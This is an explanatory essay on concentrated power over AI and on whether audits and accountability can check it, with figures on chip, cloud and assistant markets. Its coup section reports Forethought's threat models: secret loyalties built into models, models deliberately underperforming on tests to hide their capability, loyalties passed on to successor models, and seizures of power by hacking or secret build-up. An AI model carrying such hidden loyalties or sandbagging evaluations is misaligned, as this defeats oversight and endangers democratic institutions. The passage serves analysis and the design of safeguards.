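# Concentrated power over AI, and the audits and accountability rules meant to check it

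## What power, accountability and auditability mean here

A few companies and governments control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They decide who may use these systems, for what purposes and on what terms, and many of the people affected have little means of questioning those decisions. A common proposal for checking this power is to open the systems to outside inspection and make the people in control answer for what they do. Supporters expect inspection to expose abuse so that some authority can judge and penalise it, and they expect the threat of penalties to prevent much abuse.

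The proposal often concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers train a model by using software to adjust a very large collection of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI, and the processing they provide. A customer who uses a model over the internet normally has neither the weights nor the compute.

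### Power over people

The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, distinguishes two senses of power. "Power to" is the ability to do something, such as produce a good illustration without being able to draw. "Power over" is a relation between agents. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can do this by making his life better or worse, changing his options, or shaping what he believes and wants.

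AI is a means to all of these. Courts use risk scores to help decide who stays in jail before trial. A lender can write a contract under which a car stops working when the borrower misses a payment. Search engines and recommendation systems determine much of what people read. Lazar adds that it matters little whether a given system counts as AI, since a simple statistical formula can raise the same moral questions as a neural network.

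Lazar judges how much a case of power matters by its degree (how large and reliable the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people one agent has power over). AI tends to increase all three. His example is COMPAS, Northpointe's program for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Before such tools, no individual could influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions except through legislation or the courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do so by preferring one definition of fairness to another. Small effects can also add up, so someone who shifts each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent may decide the election while having hardly any power over any one voter.

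Market share differs from power. It measures how sales in a market divide among the sellers, and it can be high where power is low. A company might sell most of the world's transcription software and have little hold over its customers because they could easily switch. A police force with a face-recognition system sells nothing, yet its power over the people it watches may be considerable. Market share matters to power mainly where it leaves people without an alternative, and the people subject to a system are often not its customers. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, recounts how the Houston school district rated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm and used the ratings in decisions on dismissal and merit pay. The district was the customer, so the teachers could not switch to another product. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced the ratings.

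Who holds the power is less obvious when a machine makes the decision. Lazar thinks that designers and deployers hold it as long as they have effective control of the system, but that a system operating beyond their control may exercise power itself. He counts chatbots such as ChatGPT as fairly clear cases of this. Kun also often writes as if the AI itself were accountable. For accountability, it makes more sense to focus on the people and organisations behind the machine, because someone has to be able to pay a fine. A power-holder is therefore the person, company or state body that must answer for its control or use of AI.

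Someone can hold or use power wrongly even when the results are good. Lazar asks what the power is for, how it is used, and who holds it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, contact-tracing apps needed a Bluetooth protocol developed by Google and Apple to work properly on most phones. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but argues that public health authorities in democracies should have made the choice. An audit confirming that the protocol worked exactly as the companies described would not have answered this objection.

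### Domination

Power can also affect people when its holder does nothing. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit imagines someone facing a set of open doors and a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. The person can walk through any door, but only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this standby control and holds that it makes the choice unfree. A company that can withdraw a model from a hospital whenever it likes is in the doorkeeper's position, even if it never does so.

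The idea belongs to the republican tradition in political thought, which runs from ancient Rome to the English and American revolutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives Pettit's definition, under which people are free when nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Domination is that capacity, whether or not its holder uses it. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. If freedom were only the absence of interference, this slave would be largely free, and would become freer as he learned to stay on his master's good side. Many people find that conclusion hard to accept.

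Critics going back to William Paley in 1785 have objected that domination is only an obscure name for insecurity, and that people want good odds of avoiding interference. Pettit answers that an exceptionally benevolent master may offer excellent odds but is still a master. If Paley was right, a record of decent behaviour by AI companies would remove most of the worry. On Pettit's view, most of the worry would remain, and we should examine what stops the companies from behaving otherwise. Pettit's view seems more useful for AI, since a company can lose its good intentions when the people who held them leave. Lazar gives Twitter's change of leadership in 2022 as an example.

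"Arbitrary" in this theory means uncontrolled. It does not mean random or unjust. Philosophers have offered two accounts of what control requires:

- On the procedural account, power is not arbitrary if effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about reliably control it.
- On the democratic account, the people subject to the power must themselves control it, directly or indirectly.

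Either way, a body can have wide discretion without dominating anyone, as a central bank may when it answers for goals set by a legislature. Accountability might reduce a power-holder's domination of others without taking its power away. How much audits could contribute depends on the account. A sound audit regime with enforceable rules might satisfy the procedural account, but even flawless audits by experts who report to a regulator could leave the affected public with no control.

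### Accountability

The word "accountability" grew out of bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required England's property holders to count what they possessed, and his agents assessed and listed it in the Domesday Books. Accountability then meant that subjects gave accounts to a king. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, notes that the direction has since almost completely reversed, and that the term is now used so loosely that it can mean nearly anything good about an institution.

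Bovens, a professor of public administration, therefore defines accountability narrowly as a relation between an actor (here the power-holder) and a forum. The power-holder must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the power-holder may face consequences. The forum can be a regulator, a court, a parliament, a board or, less formally, the press and public.

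Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. For some, it is enough that a power-holder reports, gives its reasons and debates them. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of a sanction, because that possibility distinguishes accountability from providing information without commitment. The forum need not punish anyone in a given case. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anybody but can still be very effective in securing redress. Consequences can also come from a different body, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

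Kun finds all these parts in Magna Carta, the charter that England's barons forced on King John in 1215. Under clause 61, the barons were to elect twenty-five of their number to make sure the king observed it. If the king or his officials broke its terms and four of the twenty-five learned of the offence, those four were to report it to the king or his chief justice and demand immediate redress. If they did not get it, the twenty-five could enforce the charter "with all their might", which Kun reads as military force. The king was the power-holder, the twenty-five barons were the forum, and war was the consequence. The explanation fits least well, because the clause has the barons demand redress and Kun infers that the king could first give his reasons. Pope Innocent III annulled the charter later that year.

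Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato have argued for a much weaker arrangement, in which AI developers are free to release products without permission and then answer to their customers, who will leave if the product is bad. Kun compares this to a king who tells his barons to move out of England if they think he plunders too much. The comparison is too harsh for ordinary software, which people do abandon, but it is fair for anyone in the position of the Houston teachers.

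### Audit, auditability and transparency

A forum can judge only what it knows about, and audits are one way to get that information. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. Auditors must be sufficiently separate from the team that built the system, but they can work for the same company. A general study of bias in AI models is not an audit under this definition, because it doesn't assess a particular system or aim to hold anyone accountable.

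Kun describes an audit of pymetrics, a company that screened job candidates with models trained separately for each employer. The company had committed to following the four-fifths rule in American hiring guidelines, which defines harm as one group's selection rate falling below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer takes 50 of every 100 men who apply, it must take at least 40 of every 100 women. Christo Wilson and colleagues examined whether the company tested for this correctly and whether human error or deliberate manipulation could get an unfair model past the checks. Pymetrics passed, subject to stated limitations. The company was entitled to 30 days' notice before any negative finding was published, and the only sanction was the announcement of the results.

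Wilson's team worked under an agreement with the company, which makes them contracted auditors. External auditors have no contract with the audited party and are typically journalists, academics or campaign groups. Birhane and colleagues call everyone with a contract an "internal auditor", including outside firms, but it helps to distinguish hired firms from a company's own departments because they are under different pressures.

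Auditability here means that an outsider can establish what a system or organisation did and why, through records, access and tests. The European Commission's expert group on AI, in its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), defined it as the ability of a system to undergo assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes, and recommended logging and traceability from the early design phase. That definition is too narrow for frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues point out that risk also comes from computing hardware and from how a company governs itself, and that a model can do harm without ever reaching the public.

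Transparency is the availability of information to outsiders in general, which differs from both accountability and auditability. Bovens regards open government as a very important prerequisite for accountability but not a form of it, because no particular forum has to examine the information released. A company can publish hundreds of pages that nobody is able to check, while one that publishes very little can still be auditable if inspectors may see its records in confidence. The expert group said explicitly that auditability need not expose business models or intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone is not enough for frontier AI, since many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

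### The claim and its five links

Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* that audits and accountability can check concentrated power. They list seven risks that AI poses to democracy, including "power asymmetries", in which a few corporations and governments come to control data, infrastructure and decision-making. They match each risk with measures that could reduce it. For power asymmetries, the first measure is "implementing auditability and accountability policies", which they expect to make the powerful responsible for their actions and so prevent the abuse of technological power. Their other measures include disclosing how systems and decisions work, and privacy-enhancing tools. Their analysis excludes military uses of AI.

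The measures are tied to seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the same expert group wrote. These are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Accountability includes auditability and redress for people a system has harmed. The expert group's idea of accountability was looser than Bovens's, because its glossary allows for a purely ethical standard that has no legal consequences and that a firm can meet without answering to anyone. The glossary gives the example of technology firms that choose not to invest in facial recognition.

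Mentxaka and colleagues describe their mapping as conceptual and not empirically validated, and they say that it does not establish whether the measures work. It also runs together two claims of different strength. One is that auditability and accountability reduce the asymmetry of power. The other is that they prevent its abuse. A company that submits to every audit still has its weights, its compute and its customers' dependence on both, so the claim about abuse is the more plausible of the two. Spelled out, it rests on five links:

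1. The power-holder's conduct leaves a record.
2. Someone independent can inspect that record.
3. A forum judges the conduct.
4. A consequence follows if the judgement is adverse.
5. The expectation of all this restrains the power-holder beforehand.

The argument fails if any one of these fails. In Houston, the software's workings were closed to inspection, and the teachers won in court about a decade after the algorithm was introduced. The district then stopped using it, but judgement and consequence came too late to restrain anything during that decade.

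Bovens observes that many actors restrain themselves by anticipating a forum's negative verdict and adjusting their policies in advance. How strongly they do so should depend on how reliable the earlier steps are. Suppose, for illustration, that recording, inspection, judgement and consequence each work independently in four cases out of five. An abuse then meets a consequence in 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of cases. A power-holder who weighs gains against expected losses will hold back only if the penalty exceeds about 2.4 times the gain from the abuse.

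It is optimistic to assume the links are independent, because one company may keep the records, decide who sees them and pay the auditor, so a single decision can break several links at once. Kun also warns that people given great power by AI might refuse to answer. Makers of networking equipment submit to compatibility tests because nobody would buy a product that failed them, and carmakers accept roadworthiness inspections because the law requires them. Kun judges that neither market nor legal pressure is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

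## Find out who controls AI and how control becomes power

An accountability arrangement has to name who holds power, and that isn't necessarily the company whose name is on the product. Suppose a hospital uses an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI trained the model and shaped how it behaves, but Microsoft runs it in data centres it controls and could cut the hospital off. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, notes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI shares in the revenue from this kind of use but has no operational control over the compute. The hospital might therefore send a complaint to one company that the other should handle.

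Looking at AI one layer at a time helps identify who holds power over it. The layers are chips, data centres and cloud services, frontier models, data, and the products people use. At each layer, analysts should ask who could refuse to supply others and what those others could do instead.

### Map the layers

Nobody can train or run a large model without chips. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Such figures are estimates, because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. In most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch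 AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that designed them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, but smuggling probably doesn't narrow the gap much. More than 100,000 restricted chips reached China in 2024, by one estimate, and closing the gap would take millions.

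It also matters which country hosts the chips, because a government can send inspectors only into buildings on its own territory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover location, which can't be inferred from ownership because American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts the countries associated with each model. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the frontier models in the database, but an American company may train its models in another country.

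OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of frontier models, rent most of their compute, OpenAI from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The order at the top is uncertain because DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Compute is only a proxy for control over models, since a developer that rents every chip but keeps its weights private still decides how its model behaves.

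Data is the hardest layer to measure because it has no natural unit. A billion web pages that every developer can copy may give a company less control than one hospital system's records, or a log of what a billion people asked a chatbot. Listing the data that a company holds and its rivals cannot get makes more sense than trying to calculate a market share.

Published figures on the market shares of AI assistants differ widely. Digital Today reports that, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of the world's AI assistant users at the end of May 2026, Gemini had 27.7 per cent, Claude had 10.3 per cent, and every other assistant had less than 5 per cent. But according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), ChatGPT accounted for more than 81 per cent of website and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026,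 and no rival reached 10 per cent.

Graphite counted 61 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, and Sensor Tower counted 1.1 billion monthly users in May, which comes to about 56 sessions per user. The other five chatbots had fewer than 15 billion sessions combined, and Gemini and Claude alone had 907 million users, so the five averaged at most about 16 sessions per user. Either ChatGPT's users return much more often or the session counts miss a lot of activity elsewhere, such as the AI summaries in Google's search results. Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, notes that the updated report no longer compares AI search with search engines because the comparison could not be made reliably. Sessions are probably a better guide than users to who shapes what people read, but a count that leaves out search engines will understate Google's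 influence.

### Measure the concentration

Economists have two standard ways of reducing a set of market shares to one number. The four-firm share is the sum of the four largest shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all the shares, in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI is close to zero when there are many tiny firms and 10,000 in a monopoly. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. Suppose the top four firms have 20 per cent each in one market and 77, 1, 1 and 1 per cent in another. The four-firm share is 80 per cent in both, but the HHI is about 1,600 in the first and 5,900 in the second. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

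Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, lists Synergy Research Group's estimates of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26 per cent, Microsoft 19, Google 16, Oracle and Alibaba 4 each, SpaceX 3, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2 each. Twelve more companies had about 1 per cent each. The four-firm share is therefore 26 + 19 + 16 + 4 = 65 per cent, and the HHI is

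26² + 19² + 16² + (2 × 4²) + 3² + (3 × 2²) + (12 × 1²) = 1,358

These companies make up 90 per cent of the market. If no other firm has more than 1 per cent, the remaining tenth adds at most 10 points. The result for other layers is very different:

| Layer | Largest firm | Four-firm share | HHI | Equal-sized firms | Source of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, by spending, Q3 2026 | Amazon, 26% | 65% | about 1,360 | 7.4 | Haranas |
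| AI chips, by computing power shipped, Q4 2025 | Nvidia, 66% | 97% | about 4,820 | 2.1 | Voronoi |
| Assistants, by users, May 2026 | ChatGPT, 46% | 84–89% | 3,030–3,100 | 3.3 | Digital Today |
| Assistants, by sessions, September 2026 | ChatGPT, 81% | over 92% | about 6,700 | 1.5 | EconoTimes |

How concentrated AI looks depends on which layer is measured, so a defender of the industry can accurately cite the cloud figures and a critic the chip figures. It depends just as much on where the market's boundary is drawn. The four developers that used the most compute accounted for 90 per cent of the compute used by the five leading developers, but only about 34 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide.

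No single index of concentration works for AI as a whole, so the complaint should determine what to measure. Someone who fears that one chatbot will slant political news should look at each assistant's share of sessions, and someone who thinks start-ups cannot get chips should look at the markets for chips and cloud services.

### Why control concentrates

Developing a model costs largely the same whether ten people use it or a billion. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and about half of its compute went to research and training. If that half cost $8 billion, it came to about $8 for each of OpenAI's roughly one billion users. A rival that spent the same amount to reach 10 million users would have to recover $800 from each. A follower can spend less if it learns which experiments worked, because it need not repeat the failures. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's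 research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

Leading AI companies can also spend their growing revenue on more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company signed several large contracts for capacity that spring. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share after t years would be 20 × (4/3)ᵗ per cent, which is about 40 per cent after two and a half years and over 80 per cent after five. The trend could easily break before then. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and once the two companies had absorbed the spare capacity, that spending would have to more than double annually for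 their compute to keep quadrupling.

The AI Now Institute, a research group strongly critical of the industry, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that concentration has little to do with who makes the best product. It said AI research came to treat bigger as better because this suited companies that already had the data, compute and money. Cloud providers benefit too, since developers must rent compute from them. The institute also observed that the leading companies had hardly changed in two years, despite a wave of start-ups. It listed Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google).

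Later figures support the point about the list. Two companies, Anthropic and SpaceX (which had bought xAI), entered Synergy's top ten cloud providers for the first time in 2026. The institute's claim that AI had no profitable uses, and none in sight, looks much weaker after Anthropic's revenue tripled in one quarter, although revenue is not profit. Its explanation of why the field pursued scale is harder to judge. Scale suited the large companies, but larger models also performed better, as the institute acknowledges.

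Rivals also invest in one another and rent each other computing capacity. Google has invested in Anthropic and rents chips to it while competing with it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. The HHI treats these companies as independent, so it can understate how much one company's decision constrains the others. Suppliers also depend on their customers. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data centre revenue, which gives those customers some leverage over Nvidia.

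Having many users may help a developer improve its models, because their questions and corrections show where a model fails. It is unclear how large this advantage is, but a large lead in users evidently doesn't decide the competition between developers. In May 2026, ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users and Claude had 245 million, yet Anthropic had been catching up with OpenAI in revenue.

A company can also keep its strongest model for its own staff, who use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. Market share figures won't reflect this advantage because the model isn't sold. If such models greatly speed up research, the company's lead could widen while the published figures stay flat, and outsiders would need access to the company to find out.

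### How control becomes power

Chips and model weights have no effect until someone uses them. The political scientist Robert Dahl called such resources the bases of power, and distinguished them from the means of using them to affect others. Companies that control AI have several such means.

The most direct way to turn control of AI into power is to refuse access or raise its price. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely causes. Smaller developers and universities face the same market, even if neither company meant to harm them. Companies can also use products that customers already depend on. The AI Now Institute describes cloud companies automatically moving business customers to versions with new AI features and charging more for them.

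A developer also makes rules for everyone who uses its model, including what they may ask for and what kinds of business they may build on it. OpenAI has 1.1 billion monthly users, so it sets rules for more people than any national legislature except India's and China's. Its users can't vote on the rules, though they can stop using its products.

Influence over what people read is less visible. Meta uses large AI models to choose what appears in Instagram feeds, and an assistant may give one answer where a search engine would have offered ten links. Steven Lukes and other theorists after Dahl argued that people subject to this kind of power may come to accept decisions as natural. They may then never complain, so a forum that acts only on complaints will miss this influence.

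Governments can also become dependent on AI companies. A ministry that runs its services on one company's model will hesitate to penalise that company, as will a government whose economic plans depend on new data centres. The AI Now Institute argues that companies deliberately seek subsidies and public contracts to protect themselves against weak commercial returns, and that they use rivalry with China to argue against regulation. Such lobbying can weaken the rules that would make a company answerable, even if the company never tries to seize political power.

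*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, adds that technology companies have power over universities through research funding, jobs and access to the best models. Universities supply many of the people who might audit these companies, so a map of who controls AI should include the auditors.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

At the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), Kim and colleagues, including Seth Lazar, proposed an index to track how power shifts among academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Following Dahl, they treat power as a relation between two actors, A and B, so they describe each pair along six dimensions rather than giving, say, Google a single number for its total power. In the last column's example, A is a developer and B is a small firm whose product runs on A's model.

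| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources A can draw on | Weights, compute |
| Means | How A can use them to influence B | Raising prices, changing rules, ending access |
| Scope | The parts of B's behaviour that A can affect | B's features, prices and choice of customers |
| Degree | How much A can change the probability of each response | Large if B has no substitute |
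| Cost to A | What it costs A to exert influence | One small customer's fees |
| Cost to B | What it costs B to comply or refuse | Rebuilding the product on another model |

Market shares don't show how much a company would lose by using its power against another. SpaceX could hurt Anthropic by ending its lease on Colossus 1, but would lose billions of dollars in rent, while a developer that cuts off one small firm loses almost nothing.

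The index is still a concept and has no scores. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommend ten steps for building an index, and the paper carries out the first, developing a theoretical framework. To choose indicators, it recommends the Delphi method. Experts from all four groups would answer questionnaires anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own until the responses settle. Anonymity matters because the participants have power over one another, and someone from a small charity might defer to a company's experts in open discussion. The finished index would contain a profile of each actor, ratings for each pair and a written report.

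Kim and colleagues judge that the largest disparities are between the technology sector and everyone else, and that the sector is gaining power, but their evidence is thin. They cite cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. The investment clearly favours companies, but cheaper hardware and available models could help universities and small firms just as much.

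The index also concentrates on power that somebody exercises, which the literature calls episodic power, and sets aside unused capacities. Pettit's doorkeeper, who can shut any door but leaves them all open, might score very low. The "degree" dimension could correct for this if the experts rate what A could bring about as well as what it has done. Even without scores, anyone designing an accountability arrangement can fill in the six rows for the pair of actors they are worried about.

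### Rivals, open models and governments

Open-weight models count against the view that a few AI companies have a secure hold on everyone else. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can keep using it whatever the developer does later, so a hospital with its own copy doesn't depend on the developer for access. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leaders. In May 2026, Epoch AI described models like DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality. A lag of months would still leave a model within the one-year limit that Brundage and colleagues use to define the frontier. But running a model takes chips, and a hospital that rents them has only moved its dependence from the developer to the cloud provider.

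AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, but customers can still face higher prices during a shortage, as they did when rental prices rose in 2026.

AI and cloud companies do compete for customers. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports the assistant's decline against Gemini, and The American Bazaar cites Sensor Tower's finding that users are increasingly willing to switch. Similarweb's 2026 report describes a market that is both growing and splintering, according to *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63 per cent of cloud spending in the third quarter of 2025 (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025) and about 61 per cent a year later. Such competition pushes companies to offer customers better prices and quality.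 It does much less for people who never chose the product, such as the Houston teachers, and a few rivals with similar incentives may well adopt similar rules.

States have powers that companies lack, and some can force even the dominant chip designer to change what it sells and to whom. When the United States tightened export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, official Nvidia exports to China paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power there. An American court has also ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Few governments have this much leverage. A small country without large data centres or a frontier developer can ban a product within its borders, but its hospitals and ministries may then have to do without it.

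## Set out the abuses that answerability must prevent

An auditor has to know which abuses to look for, because different abuses leave different evidence. They range from an AI assistant recommending its owner's products to the violent overthrow of a government, and some of the most serious might be legal.

### Why rulers have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the Oxford research group Forethought, describes the most extreme abuse, a coup made possible by AI. The paper begins by observing that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and that any of these people can refuse. AI that could do all their work would remove this check.

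Between 1950 and 2010 more than 200 coups succeeded, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, everyone concludes that the army supports the new leaders.

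A minority can take power if the majority does nothing. Davidson thinks this would also be true of machines. If 10 per cent of an army's AI systems were loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent stood aside during a constitutional crisis, the plotter could win. So it is not safe to design military AI to do nothing by default when in doubt.

In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on the office one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. This takes time and many willing helpers, who usually need an ideology or some other justification. A leader with AI staff would have less need to persuade people.

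### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI could make coups easier. One is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. For example, an army under pressure from a rival might hurriedly buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. In some situations the robots would then follow an illegal order. A president could defend this design as simply the normal chain of command.

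Another abuse is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition deliberately built into an AI system to serve one person or group. Forethought considers executives of AI companies the people most likely to do this. A chief executive might replace the company's engineers with obedient AI and order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually the company would sell one to the army. Testing the model at the time of purchase might be too late, because the company's AI could already have put great effort into making it pass.

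The last is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Developers already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release those that are best at hacking or designing weapons. If AI takes over AI research, most of their employees will no longer need access to the best models. A few executives or officials could then have strategic advice, hacking tools and weapons designs that nobody else can match.

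Exclusive access to AI and secret loyalties reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access could give a model a secret loyalty that outsiders can't detect, and that model could deliberately do badly on tests so that nobody else learns how capable it is.

### Routes to a seizure of power

Forethought describes four routes that use military AI:

- **Flawed command:** A leader orders openly loyal military systems to carry out a coup.
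- **Secret loyalty:** Someone outside the chain of command, such as an AI company's chief executive, takes control of systems that the army believes are its own.
- **Hacking:** A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else disables some military systems and takes over the rest. This is easier if one company's AI designed most of them, because they may share the same flaws.
- **Secret build-up:** A company or official uses automated factories to produce a private force before anyone can respond.

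Only the secret build-up doesn't require the state to have automated its own forces first. Advanced AI could also help with traditional methods. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, so cheap AI labour could let a leader watch far more people and prosecute opponents selectively.

According to Davidson, a company gets exclusive access by default, but it has to hide any disloyalty in its models, possibly for years. Someone might discover the disloyalty much later by running a new test on stored weights or finding it in records of the training data. The weapons would also run on many specialised systems, which military contractors would review. By contrast, a president could act openly and claim to be acting legitimately.

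### Forethought's safeguards

The proposed safeguards start with developers, who should train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around security. Governments should accept similar limits in their contracts, buy military AI from several independent providers, and divide command of it so that no individual controls enough to stage a coup.

Developers would then have to enforce the rules, including against their own chief executives. Forethought recommends logging and reviewing how staff use models inside the company, having several people check all code used in development, and auditing models for secret loyalties. It also suggests calculating a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and storing copies in several places. If the fingerprint later changes, someone has altered the model. But this check can't detect a loyalty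 inserted during training.

Other measures would spread knowledge and capability more widely. Legislators from all major parties, auditors and a significant number of employees should know what the best models can do and who is using them. Forethought also argues against merging all frontier development into one national project unless necessary to reduce other risks, because outsiders might be unable to check its models.

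A leader seizing power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that one side can't rewrite a contract alone, and that many people would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. These are good reasons to put safeguards in place early, but the safeguards would offer little protection against a determined leader with broad support.

AI that obeys the law can also cause problems. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the American colonies broke the law when they left Britain, and Davidson conceded that law-abiding AI might lock in too much. An automated army's design would settle whom it would support in a constitutional crisis, even if no one had chosen this deliberately.

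### Abuses short of a coup

A company can abuse its control of AI without trying to take over a country. Suppose a business asks an assistant which cloud service to use, and the assistant's owner has trained it to favour the owner's service. The business sees only a plausible recommendation. In a fictional scenario from Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, people ask their AI advisers about a proposed merger between two AI companies. The advisers run on those companies' models and argue that the merger is good for the country.

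An agency could use AI for mass surveillance without secretly changing the model. Its staff once had to choose whose messages to read, but AI could read everyone's. The people being watched might not notice, and the agency might be using powers it has had for decades.

Quiet changes to a model's political behaviour have already happened. Early on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions on X, Musk's social network. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each question. Engadget noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

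xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and promised further checks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025). Grok's system prompts have since been available on the code-sharing site GitHub.

In July, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's new prompt included an instruction to assume some media information was biased. Grok had recently told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Musk had previously complained that the chatbot was parroting the established media.

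The New York Times then tested how much the changes had affected Grok. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, which effectively recreated the older versions. By 11 July, according to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion. Musk could evidently influence Grok's politics, but not very precisely.

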